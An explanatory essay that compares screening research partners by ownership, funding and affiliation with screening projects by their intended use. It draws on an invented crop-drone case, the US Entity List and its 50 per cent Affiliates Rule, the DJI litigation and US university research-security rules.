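# Screening Partners by Who Funds Them or Projects by What They Are For

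## What a screening decision has to judge

Screening, in security policy, means checking a partner, customer or project before handing over something that could do harm in the wrong hands. Governments do it when they license exports, universities when they accept foreign sponsors, and AI companies when they decide who may use their models. Entity screening is based on the partner's owner, funder, affiliation or headquarters. One example is the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. Use screening is based on what the project, item or service will do. A combined test considers both the partner and the use before refusing.

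In an invented case, a university laboratory works on computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images. A foreign company that makes agricultural drones proposes a joint project to build a model that finds diseased or thirsty plants in aerial images. The company would pay for two doctoral students, lend the laboratory several drones and supply images of its customers' fields. In return it would receive the trained model and send one of its engineers to the laboratory for a year. A fund run by its home government holds 20 per cent of the company's shares, a ministry there pays part of the company's research costs, and its chief scientist has a second post at a university that does defence research.

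An entity screener starts with the company. The Government of Canada's *Research security*, a checklist for firms entering research partnerships, has a section headed "Know your partner". It covers whether a foreign government influences or controls the partner, whether Canada has sanctioned the partner or its country, and whether the partner has been charged with or convicted of fraud, espionage or theft of intellectual property, especially in the past five years. Guidance from the Government of Canada (2022) recommends identifying the partner's shareholders, parent companies and subsidiaries, checking biographies against other sources, and looking up the partner's other projects. A screener could find the state fund, the ministry's money and the scientist's second post this way without learning what the drones photograph.

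A use screener starts with the model. The second half of the same Canadian checklist, "Know your research", covers whether the technology has military or intelligence applications, whether it appears on a list of sensitive or export-controlled technologies, and whether the work touches critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The answers place the project in a technical field but don't establish what it is for. To judge that, the screener has to ask which objects the model will learn to recognise and how small they can be, whether it runs on the drone during flight or on an office computer the next morning, and whether the company can retrain it on other pictures. A program that marks yellowing leaves on a map overnight is a long way from a weapon, but one that picks out a chosen kind of object in flight and steers towards it is much closer, even if it was built to find thistles.

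Screeners need to know whether someone will later do harm with what a project gave them, but neither kind of screener can observe this. Ownership is evidence about what a partner may want or what its government could make it do, while a project description is evidence about what the partner could do with the result. Much of the dispute between the two approaches is about which kind of evidence is better, and for which transfers.

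### What can pass from one partner to another

A capability transfer is the passing of goods, knowledge, skills, computing power or model access that lets the recipient do something it could not do before. The crop project involves nearly every channel. Goods are the easiest to see, and here they include drones, cameras and chips. Know-how includes code, labelled images, training methods and knowledge of what failed. Trained people carry know-how with them, and the visiting engineer will go home after a year. If the engineer has a login to the university's cluster, computing power can pass without any hardware moving. The company might also get model access without holding a copy, by sending images to the laboratory's model over the internet and receiving answers.

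A sponsor's money flows towards the laboratory, but the sponsor can still gain capability by acquiring rights to the results. The 2022 Canadian guidance therefore tells researchers to look for patents that originated in Canada and now belong to a foreign partner. An investment or grant in the other direction pays for the recipient's staff and equipment.

Mistakes are easier to undo in some channels than in others. A university can close an account on its cluster the day it grows suspicious, but it cannot take back what an engineer has learned, so it has to screen engineers before they arrive. Customs officers see little besides the drones, and border inspections would not catch the unconsented transfer of research knowledge to foreign governments, which the Government of Canada's *Open Source Due Diligence Summary* places among the most significant national security risks to research.

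Published science complicates the matter because publication transfers knowledge to everybody. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) defines fundamental research as work whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". Responding to Soviet technology gathering during the Cold War, the White House decided that such results should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should classify work it needs to control. US export rules still largely exempt fundamental research. The White House relied on a National Academy of Sciences study which found that technology had reached the Soviet Union by many routes, and that universities and open publication were a minor one. But the White House also expected a larger problem as partnerships between government, universities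 and industry grew, and the crop project is such a partnership.

Whether the crop project counts as fundamental research depends on its contract. If the laboratory publishes the model, the images and the method, refusing the company denies it only a year of working alongside the students, an early look at the results, and help when something breaks. If the company may keep the model to itself, the project looks more like the proprietary research that the 1985 definition excludes, and refusing the company denies it much more.

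### Harmful uses and dual uses

Most screening rules address some mix of weapons, repression and cyberattack. The crop project's model, which finds small objects from the air, could help a weapon find a target or help police follow people across open country. It has little connection to cyberattack, which would be the first concern with an AI model that writes software.

Technology is dual-use when it has both civilian and military applications. Drones are a clear example. United24 Media's *Russia Forms Units of Agricultural Drones to Mirror Ukrainian Tactics* describes how a Ukrainian airborne brigade turned the Vampire, a drone designed for farm work, into a bomber that lifts up to 20 kilograms of explosives. The outlet has links to the Ukrainian government, but the trade press has reported similar conversions. Army Recognition's *Ukrainian farm drone now armed with PKM 7.62mm machine gun*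 describes a gun mounted on an Agras T30, a farm drone with an AI engine for handling different crops. Army Recognition thinks the Ukrainians probably modified that engine to manage the gun's rate of fire.

The same is true of software. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo and Panth (2026), at an Indian university, tested how well detection models work in poor conditions. They made greyscale, thermal, night-vision and other versions of a set of drone images of military scenes. Their index terms include YOLOv11, a general-purpose object detector that a crop laboratory might also use. Their project and the crop laboratory's would differ largely in the pictures used to train the model, and the company in the invented case would own the drones that take the pictures.

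If a possible military use were enough to rule out a project, a use screener would have to refuse nearly all drone research. The usual answer is to ask about the degree of military use. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), a case about the Chinese drone maker DJI, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that a company does not contribute to a country's defence industry merely by making a product that can serve both civilian and military markets. The product must have "substantial" military application. The court thought DJI's drones easily met that standard, since Russian and Ukrainian forces had fitted some with small explosives, and it gave no weight to the company's own ban on combat use. An appeals court later overturned this part of the ruling, but its reasons concerned how the Pentagon had explained itself, not the definition.

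Advocates of use screening do not always acknowledge that a use is seldom harmful in itself. Guidance on research partnerships from the Government of Canada (2023) refers to the weapon systems and surveillance technology of "hostile states", and "hostile" describes a user. Russian and Ukrainian forces have both converted farm drones for combat. A government that arms Ukraine will regard Russia's conversions as a danger and Ukraine's as ingenuity, although the engineering is much the same. Use screening for weapons therefore usually relies on some judgement about the end user, the party that ends up with the item. Screening for repression depends less on this judgement, because tracking peaceful protesters is objectionable whoever does it.

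### Four facts about a partner

People who call a company "foreign-backed" or "state-linked" may be referring to who owns it, who funds it, what affiliations its staff have, or where it is based. In the crop-drone case, private investors own most of the company and a state fund owns a fifth. Customers and a ministry fund it, one senior scientist has a tie to a defence university, and its headquarters are abroad.

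Each fact supports a different worry. An owner with enough votes can give orders, which a holder of 20 per cent usually cannot do alone. A funder can attach conditions and ask for results, but its influence may end when the money does. An employee with two posts can carry know-how from one to the other without the company deciding anything. Location determines whose law applies, and the Government of Canada warns in its *Research security* checklist that some states have laws or practices that compel every organisation and individual to hand over information, technology and intellectual property. That worry would apply even to a company with no state money or military ties.

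The litigation over DJI shows how much these facts can differ within a single company. DJI makes drones for hobbyists, businesses and, as DroneDJ notes, farmers. The Pentagon first put it on a list of "Chinese military companies" in October 2022, and companies on the list now cannot contract with the US defence or homeland security departments. In 2025 the District Court examined each of the Pentagon's grounds for the listing separately.

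The Pentagon named three state-owned investors in DJI but gave no evidence of the size of any stake, and the court found the proof of ownership insufficient. The court also thought that one instance of DJI working with China's industry ministry on national drone standards was too little to show a close association. This concerned the company's own affiliation, whereas universities more often ask about individual researchers. The location ground required the Pentagon to show that DJI was in a "military-civil fusion enterprise zone", an industrial district where civilian firms and the military exchange technology. The Pentagon relied on a 2019 announcement that DJI would build in Xi'an, but confusingly cited a DJI building in Shenzhen, more than 1,000 miles away. Of the four grounds, the court accepted only state assistance. A Chinese planning agency had recognised DJI as a "National Enterprise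 Technology Center", a status that brings tax breaks and cash subsidies of 5 to 15 million yuan, or roughly $700,000 to $2 million.

Writing for the appeals court in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) upheld the finding on state assistance. The panel sent back the question of whether DJI contributes to China's defence industry, because the Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation and the lower court had supplied its own reasons. DJI stayed on the list in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*. The Pentagon had already published a new list in June 2026, with further allegations of affiliation, including one with the paramilitary People's Armed Police, and a renewed claim about a fusion zone. The appeals court did not decide whether the facts support these allegations.

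These rulings are about the Pentagon's evidence rather than DJI's actual ties. DJI said in its complaint that it rents office space in Xi'an's high-tech zone, which the court accepted as a fusion zone, but the court could not count the office as evidence because the Pentagon had not put it in the record. According to DJI, American and other international companies also have premises there, so even a proven address would be weak evidence of any one tenant's ties.

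Funding was the only ground that held up, and it also applies to many other companies. DJI was one of 1,636 recognised centres, and it told the court that the programme includes makers of cars, dishwashers and sausages. The District Court replied that assistance alone does not put a company on the list, because the Pentagon must also show that the company contributes to the defence industry.

### Misses and false alarms

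Screening can miss a harmful project, in which case the crop model ends up guiding munitions. It can also raise a false alarm and block a harmless project, so that the students lose their funding and the farmers go without the model. For a test of given accuracy, a stricter threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. An entity screener sets a stricter threshold by refusing any company with a state shareholder, instead of only those with a state majority. A use screener does the same by refusing projects with any military application, instead of only those with a substantial one.

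When the harm is rare, a screening test can flag many innocent people for each violator it catches. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with lie-detector tests of staff in US security agencies. If 20 of 10,000 employees are serious violators and a test catches 16 of them, it would also flag about 1,600 of the 9,980 innocent employees, even at an accuracy that the Council considered better than polygraphs reach in the field. About 1 per cent of the people flagged would be violators, and four violators would pass.

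If p is the share of real offenders in the group tested, s the share of offenders the test catches, and f the share of innocent people it flags, then the number of false alarms for every correct catch is f(1 − p) / (s × p). With f at 0.16, s at 0.80 and p at 0.002, the result is about 100. In a group where half are guilty, as might be true of a detective's list of suspects, the same test produces one false alarm for every five catches. The Council found that the share of offenders matters far more than the accuracy of the test or the threshold, and stressed that its conclusions hold for any diagnostic procedure of similar accuracy. It warned against taking the exact figures literally, since they depend on a simplified model.

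Nobody has comparable figures for how accurately ownership or a project description predicts misuse, so these numbers can't be applied directly to research partnerships, but the same reasoning holds. If very few crop-imaging projects ever contribute to a weapon, most of those that a strict screener refuses will be harmless, whether the screener judges by funder or by purpose. One remedy is to narrow the pool, for instance by checking only projects in sensitive fields, where harmful ones are presumably more common. But if the list of sensitive fields omits agriculture, the crop project will go unexamined.

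Another remedy is to treat a flag as a reason to look harder, not as a verdict, but this takes investigators and time. A high rate of false alarms may also be worth accepting if a single miss would be catastrophic. The National Research Council regarded that as a value judgement for elected officials or their appointees, which science can inform but not settle. It also noted that screening can harm security itself, for example through the loss of capable people and the complacency it can cause. Complacency may be the more serious harm, because the people it is most important to stop have the strongest reason to study the screen. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) makes this point about spies who train themselves to appear truthful. A company can likewise rearrange its shareholders or rewrite its project description.

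Screeners also learn little from their own mistakes. They never find out whether a project they refused would have been harmless, and another country's military may use one they approved for years before anyone discovers it. Screeners therefore have to guess the share of proposals that are harmful, which is the most important number in the calculation.

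## The case for screening by ownership: export control lists

Screeners who don't know how many proposals are harmful can still improve their odds by focusing on parties they already have reason to suspect. The US Entity List does this for exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export licensing agency, created the list in 1997 in response to nuclear proliferation. BIS (2008) later widened it to cover parties whose activities go against US national security or foreign policy. By autumn 2025 it included more than 3,400 parties, according to Kharon, which sells customer-screening data.

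### How a party gets on and off the list

To list a foreign party under BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities*, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has acted against US interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. Examples include supporting terrorists; supplying parts, technology or finance for weapons in ways that harm those interests; and obstructing US inspectors who come to check where an exported item ended up. BIS can also list a company that is not at fault, for example because its government keeps refusing to let the inspectors in. It can list an address that several suspect firms share, but it cannot list a US person.

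State ownership is not among the examples the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives of reasons to put a party on the Entity List. In the list's original form, exporters screen by entity because they only have to look up a name, but officials choose the names based on what they think those parties have done or will do.

The End-User Review Committee, which includes officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury, decides which parties to list. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member agency can propose a party, and the committee votes within 30 days unless all its members agree to wait. Adding a party takes a majority vote. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to two higher interagency bodies in turn, and then to the President.

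Once a party is on the list, exporters need a licence to send it whatever its entry specifies. An entry may cover only the items on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of sensitive goods, software and technology, or it may cover everything subject to US export rules, including ordinary goods that most other customers could buy without a licence. For some listed firms, the requirement extends to goods that foreign factories make with US technology. BIS also withdraws nearly all the exceptions that would otherwise let exporters ship without a licence.

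Exporters can always apply for a licence to supply a listed entity, so a listing is not quite a ban. BIS generally starts from a presumption of denial, according to its *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025). Some entries provide for case-by-case review instead, and here the item's use matters again. For one group of listed firms, for example, BIS reviews case by case any foreign-made item that supports telecoms equipment below the 5G level.

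A party that wants to get off the list writes to the committee's chair with its evidence, and the agencies vote on the request under the same timetable. BIS may remove a party that has stopped the activity and is unlikely to resume it. But removal takes a unanimous vote, so one agency can keep a party on the list even if only a bare majority voted to add it, and the export rules allow no further appeal. This arrangement deliberately tolerates false alarms to avoid misses. Still, BIS has the committee review the whole list every year, and one Chinese entity came off in November 2025, according to *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025), a report by the Chinese business outlet Caixin.

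### The Affiliates Rule

Until September 2025, a listing covered a company and its branches in the same country, but not its legally separate subsidiaries. A listed firm could therefore register a new business and keep buying through it. The Wire China reported that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, had 131 majority-owned subsidiaries outside the restrictions in the summer of 2025. BIS could list subsidiaries one at a time and often did, but each addition took another rule, which is much more work than registering another company.

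The Affiliates Rule, which BIS published in the Federal Register (2025), took effect on 29 September 2025. It extended every listing to any foreign company in which listed parties together own at least 50 per cent, directly or through other companies. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, described this as "closing the loopholes".

BIS copied this 50 percent rule from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US financial sanctions. Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities* (2014), a company counts as sanctioned if sanctioned persons together own half or more of it, even if the company is not on a sanctions list. BIS reasoned that exporters who already traced owners for the Treasury would find the new duty familiar.

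BIS went further than the Treasury by adding together stakes held by parties on three lists: the Entity List, a separate list of foreign military customers, and part of the Treasury's sanctions list. The strictest conditions on any of these owners then apply to the whole company. In BIS's example, company A faces a presumption of denial for all items and company B faces milder terms. If A holds 35 per cent of a firm and B holds 15, the firm is exactly half owned by listed parties, so A's terms apply to it. They would still apply if the two stakes were reversed.

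### The ownership arithmetic

Stakes held by different listed parties add up. If one listed company owns 30 per cent of a firm and another owns 25 per cent, the listed share is 55 per cent and the restrictions apply, even if the two owners are unrelated.

When ownership runs through a chain of companies, BIS assesses each link separately instead of multiplying the stakes. Suppose a listed parent owns 60 per cent of firm B, and B owns 50 per cent of firm C. The parent's economic share of C is 30 per cent, but C is still restricted. BIS treats B as listed because a listed party owns more than half of it, so B's whole 50 per cent stake in C counts. According to *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025), a client note by the law firm Davis Polk, OFAC calls this the "light switch" principle, meaning that each company in the chain is either restricted or not.

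Davis Polk gives an example in which a listed company owns 49 per cent of B and 40 per cent of C, while B owns the other 60 per cent of C. The listed company's economic share of C is 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.4, or about 69 per cent. Under Treasury practice, C is still not covered. The listed company's 49 per cent stake in B is too small for B's holding in C to count, so only the direct 40 per cent does. Davis Polk expects BIS to take the same view, although BIS has not explicitly said so. The rule can therefore cover a firm in which a listed party has an economic share of 30 per cent and exclude one in which the share is 69 per cent.

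Ownership totals under the rule are easy to miscalculate. The US-China Business Council (2025), which represents about 270 American companies that do business in China, considered a firm with two listed owners, one holding 30 per cent and the other 25 per cent, where a third listed party owned half of the second owner. It halved the 25 per cent stake, got a total of 42.5 per cent, and concluded that the rule would not cover the firm. Under the method in BIS's own example, the 25 per cent stake counts in full, so the total is 55 per cent and the rule covers the firm.

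If a listed party holds a significant minority stake in a customer, such as 49 per cent, or their boards overlap, BIS treats this as a "red flag" that the exporter has to look into. An exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a customer but cannot find out how much generally has to apply for a licence before shipping. Liability is strict, so an exporter that supplies a firm half-owned by a listed party breaks the rules even if it did not know who owned the firm, though BIS considers knowledge when setting the penalty.

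The invented crop-drone company would probably pass. A state fund owns 20 per cent of it, but the Affiliates Rule does not count state ownership as such, so the stake would matter only if the fund were on one of the lists. Even then, the company would be well below the threshold, and a US firm selling it cameras would only have to proceed with caution. The scientist's second post at a defence university would not count towards the threshold either, though an exporter might well treat it as a reason to ask more questions.

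Estimates of how many firms the rule would add come mainly from companies that sell ownership data and benefit if exporters think screening is a large task. WireScreen (2025) found more than 20,000 Chinese entities, compared with roughly 1,300 China-related parties already on the Entity List. That total includes companies that have closed or had their registration revoked, and only about a third of the companies on the list had an active subsidiary above the threshold. Sayari's *BIS50* (2025) puts the number of newly restricted entities in the tens of thousands. BIS expected only 245 extra licence applications a year. These figures are compatible if most of the subsidiaries buy nothing from the United States, or if exporters drop doubtful customers instead of applying for licences.

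### Why its defenders would rather check owners than purposes

The most obvious advantage is speed. An exporter can type a customer's name into the Consolidated Screening List, the government's combined database of restricted parties, without understanding the customer's engineering or trusting its account of what the goods are for. A screener would need help from someone who understands detection models to judge the purpose of the crop-drone project.

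The Affiliates Rule made this screening somewhat slower because the public database no longer names everyone under restriction. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* explains that BIS now wants exporters to check the database and then screen separately for ownership. Even so, a shareholding usually leaves a record somewhere, which may not be true of an intention to misuse a model.

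Money and know-how can also move from one project to another, which is the most serious argument against looking at projects alone. Suppose a listed drone maker has $10 million for research and plans to spend $6 million on crop imaging and $4 million on a guided munition. A foreign partner then pays $3 million of the cost of the crop work. An audit would confirm that all the partner's money went to crop imaging, but the company can now spend $7 million on the munition. A screener who approved the crop project based on its use would have described it correctly and still helped pay for a weapon. Similarly, an engineer who has learned to fit a detection model onto a farm drone's small computer can do the same for another kind of drone.

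The strength of this argument depends on what the company would have done without the partner. The $3 million frees money for the munition only if the company would otherwise have paid for the crop work itself. If it would have dropped crop imaging, the munition still gets $4 million. The argument is also weaker when the parent is a large state-backed group that could fund its weapons work anyway but lacks something else, such as advanced chips or experienced staff. In that case the screener should worry more about what the group could learn from the project than about the money it frees.

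A parent company can act more directly, by giving orders. A subsidiary's managers may sincerely promise that the chips they buy will stay in the agricultural division, but a majority owner can usually overrule or replace them. BIS relies on this kind of reasoning when it treats every half-owned affiliate as a diversion risk, without asking whether the affiliate has done anything wrong. The risk is that goods will pass from the affiliate to its listed owner.

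The argument from compulsion applies to the laws of a company's home country as well as to its shareholdings, and those laws are the worry behind the Canadian government's checklist. BIS has moved some way in this direction. Its November 2026 rule on remote computing depends partly on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

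The last advantage is that a clear ownership threshold is easy to enforce. The Pentagon struggled in court to prove that DJI had close ties to the Chinese state, partly because "close" is a matter of judgement. Proving a majority shareholding would have taken little more than a share register. A clear threshold also makes strict liability easier to defend, because it is less harsh to penalise an exporter for failing to establish that a listed party owned half of a customer than for failing to notice that the customer was under that party's influence.

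A listed group can also evade a fixed ownership threshold by cutting its stake from 50 per cent to 49, while keeping most of its influence. BIS anticipated this to some extent, since it invited comments on whether the threshold should be lower and kept the power to list any firm below it by name.

### Objections and replies

Critics of lists complain that officials draw them up after the fact. Officials need evidence before they can name anybody, so a new company, or an old one that has not been caught, passes the check. Defenders can answer that BIS may list a party for the risk it poses, without waiting for a violation, and that the Affiliates Rule blocks the easiest way for a listed firm to get a new name. This answers the complaint well for spin-offs, but not for companies that have no listed owner.

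Politics can add to the delay. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that an interagency panel had approved adding the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. The Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. An exporter who checked the list for those firms in the meantime would not have learned of the panel's approval.

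The breadth of the lists causes a different problem. The US-China Business Council points to Chinese civilian hospitals that carry military designations. It argues that under the Affiliates Rule, exporters had to assume these hospitals needed licences for almost all American goods, from MRI scanners to basic reagents, which delayed some critical medical supplies. The Council represents companies that sell such goods, but BIS confirmed that hospitals and medical centres get no special treatment.

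BIS can reply that an exporter can apply for a licence to supply a legitimate hospital, and that the hospital can ask the committee to exclude it from its owner's listing. Neither option helped much in practice. Exclusion requires the same unanimous vote as removal, and most licence applications start from a presumption of denial. In early October 2025 a lapse in government funding had also halted most of BIS's licensing work, as Davis Polk noted. A temporary licence did allow some transactions, mainly those in allied countries and those with joint ventures that had a US or allied partner.

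The argument about interchangeable funds is also weakest here. A hospital that cannot buy an American scanner will probably buy another make, and any money an army saves on reagents is small beside the harm to patients who go without them. The Council proposed exempting hospitals unless there was concrete evidence of a link to military programmes, and limiting the automatic extension to affiliates that deal in items on the Commerce Control List. Both changes would make the rule a combined test, since BIS would have to consider the item or its use as well as the owner.

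The Council also objects that ownership is a poor stand-in for control. The rule covers a joint venture in which two unrelated listed companies each hold 30 per cent, although neither can run it alone. It does not cover a company in which one listed party holds 49 per cent and has special rights to direct operations, although the danger of diversion may be greater. The Council suggested restricting a firm only if one listed owner held at least half of it or controlled it by other means. That would fit the argument from compulsion better than the present rule, but exporters would have to read shareholder agreements, which are often private, and the rule would lose its clear threshold. BIS can list the 49 per cent company by name, while the joint venture would have to ask for an exclusion.

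These complaints reflect a dispute about who should investigate ownership. According to the Council, the Treasury's sanctions rest on ownership intelligence that the government gathers, whereas the Affiliates Rule leaves exporters to trace owners through several layers of companies in countries that disclose little. The Council wanted BIS to publish an indicative list of affiliates and to protect exporters who had made reasonable checks. BIS has said only that it may publish guidance about particular firms.

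### Lists as bargaining chips

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. Husch Blackwell's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China* traces the suspension to a trade deal announced on 1 November. In return, China agreed to suspend its new export controls on rare earths for the same period (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*). BIS suspended the whole rule, even for affiliates of listed parties outside China, which had no part in the deal. The rule was due to return automatically after a year (Federal Register, 2025), but shortly before that date BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

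Critics can fairly question the delay, because BIS had said that half-owned affiliates of listed parties were a diversion risk, and those affiliates had the same owners on 10 November as on 29 September. The government evidently decided that the risk was worth taking for what it got in return. Another drawback is that the delay gave listed groups a year to bring their holdings below 50 per cent. Egan and colleagues advised their clients to use the same year to prepare for the rule's return.

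A defender of the deal can point out that the Entity List has served foreign policy as well as security since at least 2008, and that access to rare earths is a real gain. The suspension also left the list itself unchanged, so the listed parents are still restricted and BIS can still add their subsidiaries one by one, as Husch Blackwell notes. A government could also trade away a control on a particular use, but a list is easier to bargain over because negotiators can add, hold back or remove one name without touching the rest.

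China has used its own export control list in the same way. In April 2025 it added 16 US entities to the list and banned exports of dual-use items to them, but it later suspended the measures. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), the Ministry of Commerce extended the suspension for two months from 10 November 2026 as part of carrying out what the two countries had agreed in trade talks. During the suspension, Chinese exporters must still apply for a licence to send dual-use items to any of the 16, and the ministry grants licences to those that meet its requirements. The Chinese suspension is due to end at about the same time as the American one.

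## The case for screening by funding and affiliation: university rules

Export lists work poorly for universities because universities ship few goods, their foreign partners are often public institutions with no shareholders to trace, and export rules largely exempt the fundamental research that university staff do. The US government has therefore written separate rules about who pays universities and whom their researchers work with. It enforces them mainly by threatening to withhold research grants.

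These rules can restrict work with a partner that other rules would allow. The hypothetical crop-drone company would probably pass the Affiliates Rule, even though its chief scientist also holds a post at a defence university. But if that university were on the Pentagon's list of problematic foreign institutions, an American laboratory would need a waiver to spend Pentagon money on research with the scientist, regardless of what the drones photographed.

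### Disclosure, funding bars and state laws

Section 117 of the Higher Education Act of 1965 requires universities to report large foreign gifts and contracts to the Department of Education. The threshold has long been $250,000 from one foreign source in a calendar year. Section 117 doesn't forbid any gifts, so a university can keep money it has reported unless another law forbids it. The penalties are mild. The government can sue a university to make it file, and can recover its costs if the failure was deliberate.

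Disclosure helps only if somebody reads the reports. *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the reporting portal that the Department of Education opened at the start of 2026. In February the Education Department brought in the State Department to help run the portal, check that universities comply and look for threats.

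The version of the DETERRENT Act sent to a Senate committee on 31 March 2025 would lower the reporting threshold for most foreign sources to $50,000 (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill had not become law a year later, when Mayer Brown still described it as legislation that Congress had "advanced". The National Science Foundation already requires its grantees to report support of $50,000 or more linked to countries of concern, according to *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026) from the Association of American Universities (AAU), which represents leading research universities.

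Other rules do impose bans, as conditions on federal money. The Wolf Amendment of 2011 stops NASA from funding bilateral work with Chinese entities. The BIOSECURE Act, part of the defence act for fiscal 2026, bars grant recipients from using equipment or services from designated biotechnology companies in federally funded work, though Mayer Brown notes that existing contracts are exempt for five years. Both laws apply regardless of what the research is for. A laboratory can't use federal money to have a designated company sequence wheat genes, just as it can't for human genomes.

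State laws can go further and restrict hiring. The University of Florida's 2023 policy against hiring Chinese nationals into certain research posts rested on state law, according to Granted AI (2026), a commercial blog about grants. Nationality is a much weaker clue than the facts a screener would check about a company, because it is poor evidence of who employs or pays a scientist. It is also harder to change than a job at a defence university. In Granted AI's view, a 2026 proposal from the White House budget office, covering all federal awards, would not copy the Florida approach.

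Scientists have also objected that that proposal would narrow the exemption for fundamental research, which has protected most university collaboration since the Cold War. The advocacy group Stand Up for Science, quoted by AIP, warned that ending the exemption could put a vast amount of government research under new restrictions and slow international projects while officials processed licences.

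### The Section 1286 list

The list that most directly affects individual researchers comes from the Pentagon. According to AAU, Section 1286 of the defence act for fiscal 2019 requires the Pentagon to name foreign academic institutions that have acted maliciously or that are directed by their country's military or intelligence agencies. An institution can therefore be listed solely because of who directs it. In slides for universities, Pentagon officials described the listed institutions as "confirmed" to engage in problematic activity.

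The current version is the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, which came out in July 2026. It names 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, along with six talent recruitment programmes, through which governments pay scientists abroad to bring their expertise home. It gives each institution's name and country but not the reason for listing it. The reason is obvious for China's Naval Submarine Academy, but much harder to guess for a marine biology centre in Russia's Far East or for Moscow's Higher School of Economics. Readers can't tell whether such an institution was listed for something it did or only for who controls it.

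The Pentagon listed some universities whole, including Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, but only parts of others. At Tsinghua University it named only a centre for international security, and at Huazhong University of Science and Technology only a defence laboratory that works on processing multi-spectral images. Farm drones often collect such images because sick plants reflect infrared light differently from healthy ones. A crop-imaging group could therefore work with most of Huazhong's departments but not with the laboratory whose skills it might most want. These narrower entries partly screen by use, because officials have already asked which part of the university serves the military.

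The penalty for working with a listed institution used to be mostly reputational. Section 238 of the fiscal 2025 defence act then barred Pentagon grants and contracts to universities "for the specific purposes of" fundamental research with a listed institution, according to AAU's summary, *FY25 NDAA Research Security Provisions* (2024). Congress extended the ban in Section 215 of the next year's act. An assistant secretary can waive the ban case by case if the work serves national security, and must tell the armed services committees.

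The Pentagon describes the ban more broadly. It says that since fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, it may not spend any funds on fundamental research that "involves" collaboration with a listed institution or uses the institution's equipment, and that the ban extends to all the institution's employees. AAU's summary of Section 215 instead emphasizes whether an individual receives support from a listed entity. These descriptions all cover a Pentagon grant for a joint project with a listed university, but they differ on nearly everything else a scientist is likely to do.

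### One researcher, one co-author

A hypothetical roboticist at an American university has a Pentagon grant for research on steering drones indoors. A former student now teaches at Tianjin University, which is on the list, and the two want to write a paper on counting apples in orchard photographs.

If the roboticist names the former student as a partner in a new Pentagon proposal, the ban applies and the project can go ahead only with a waiver. If the roboticist doesn't mention the paper but works on it for some hours paid for by the existing grant, whether the ban applies depends on its wording. The grant was specifically for indoor navigation, which suggests that the statute doesn't cover the paper, but the Pentagon could argue that research it funded now involves a listed institution.

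The roboticist could also write the paper at weekends on a private computer, and the funding ban would not apply because no Pentagon money would be involved. But the Pentagon warns that working with anyone affiliated with a listed institution "constitutes a compliance risk" and may hurt a researcher's eligibility for federal funding, which also comes from many other agencies. The University of Illinois advises staff with collaborators in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia to consult the list and contact its research security office before going ahead. A roboticist with a laboratory to fund may well decide that one paper about apples isn't worth the risk.

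So far, nobody has asked what the paper is for. An official considering a waiver might be the first to ask, but apple counting would be hard to justify as a national security interest. The restriction also depends on where the co-author works. It would end the day the former student moved to Tsinghua's engineering school, although the student would know as much about drones as before.

A defender of the ban would say that the roboticist cannot easily judge the risk. Tianjin University may have defence projects, and the former student may not be free to mention them or refuse to help with them. A rule about employers spares American scientists from investigating their friends. Congress can also decide which research the Pentagon pays for, and a scientist who loses a grant can still publish. This defence is strongest where the roboticist would be teaching the former student things that are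 not in the paper, such as how to get a detection model to run on a small drone, but it is weak for a finished data set that both of them plan to put online.

### Attempts to widen the ban

In 2024, House members tried to make the ban depend on the university or the researcher rather than the grant. One House provision would have denied Pentagon money to any university that had an agreement with entities of concern in four countries, unless it got a waiver. Another would have barred lead researchers on sensitive Pentagon projects from taking money or benefits from such entities for ten years afterwards. Congress dropped both and adopted the Senate's narrower text, according to AAU.

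John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, followed with a broader proposal, usually known as the SAFE Research Act. His amendment, filed that August (U.S. House, 2025), would have made a researcher ineligible for an award if any collaborator had been affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity" in the previous five years, with an exception for ties that ended soon after the law passed. Congress left it out of the final defence act, and AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement* lists the extension of the existing ban instead.

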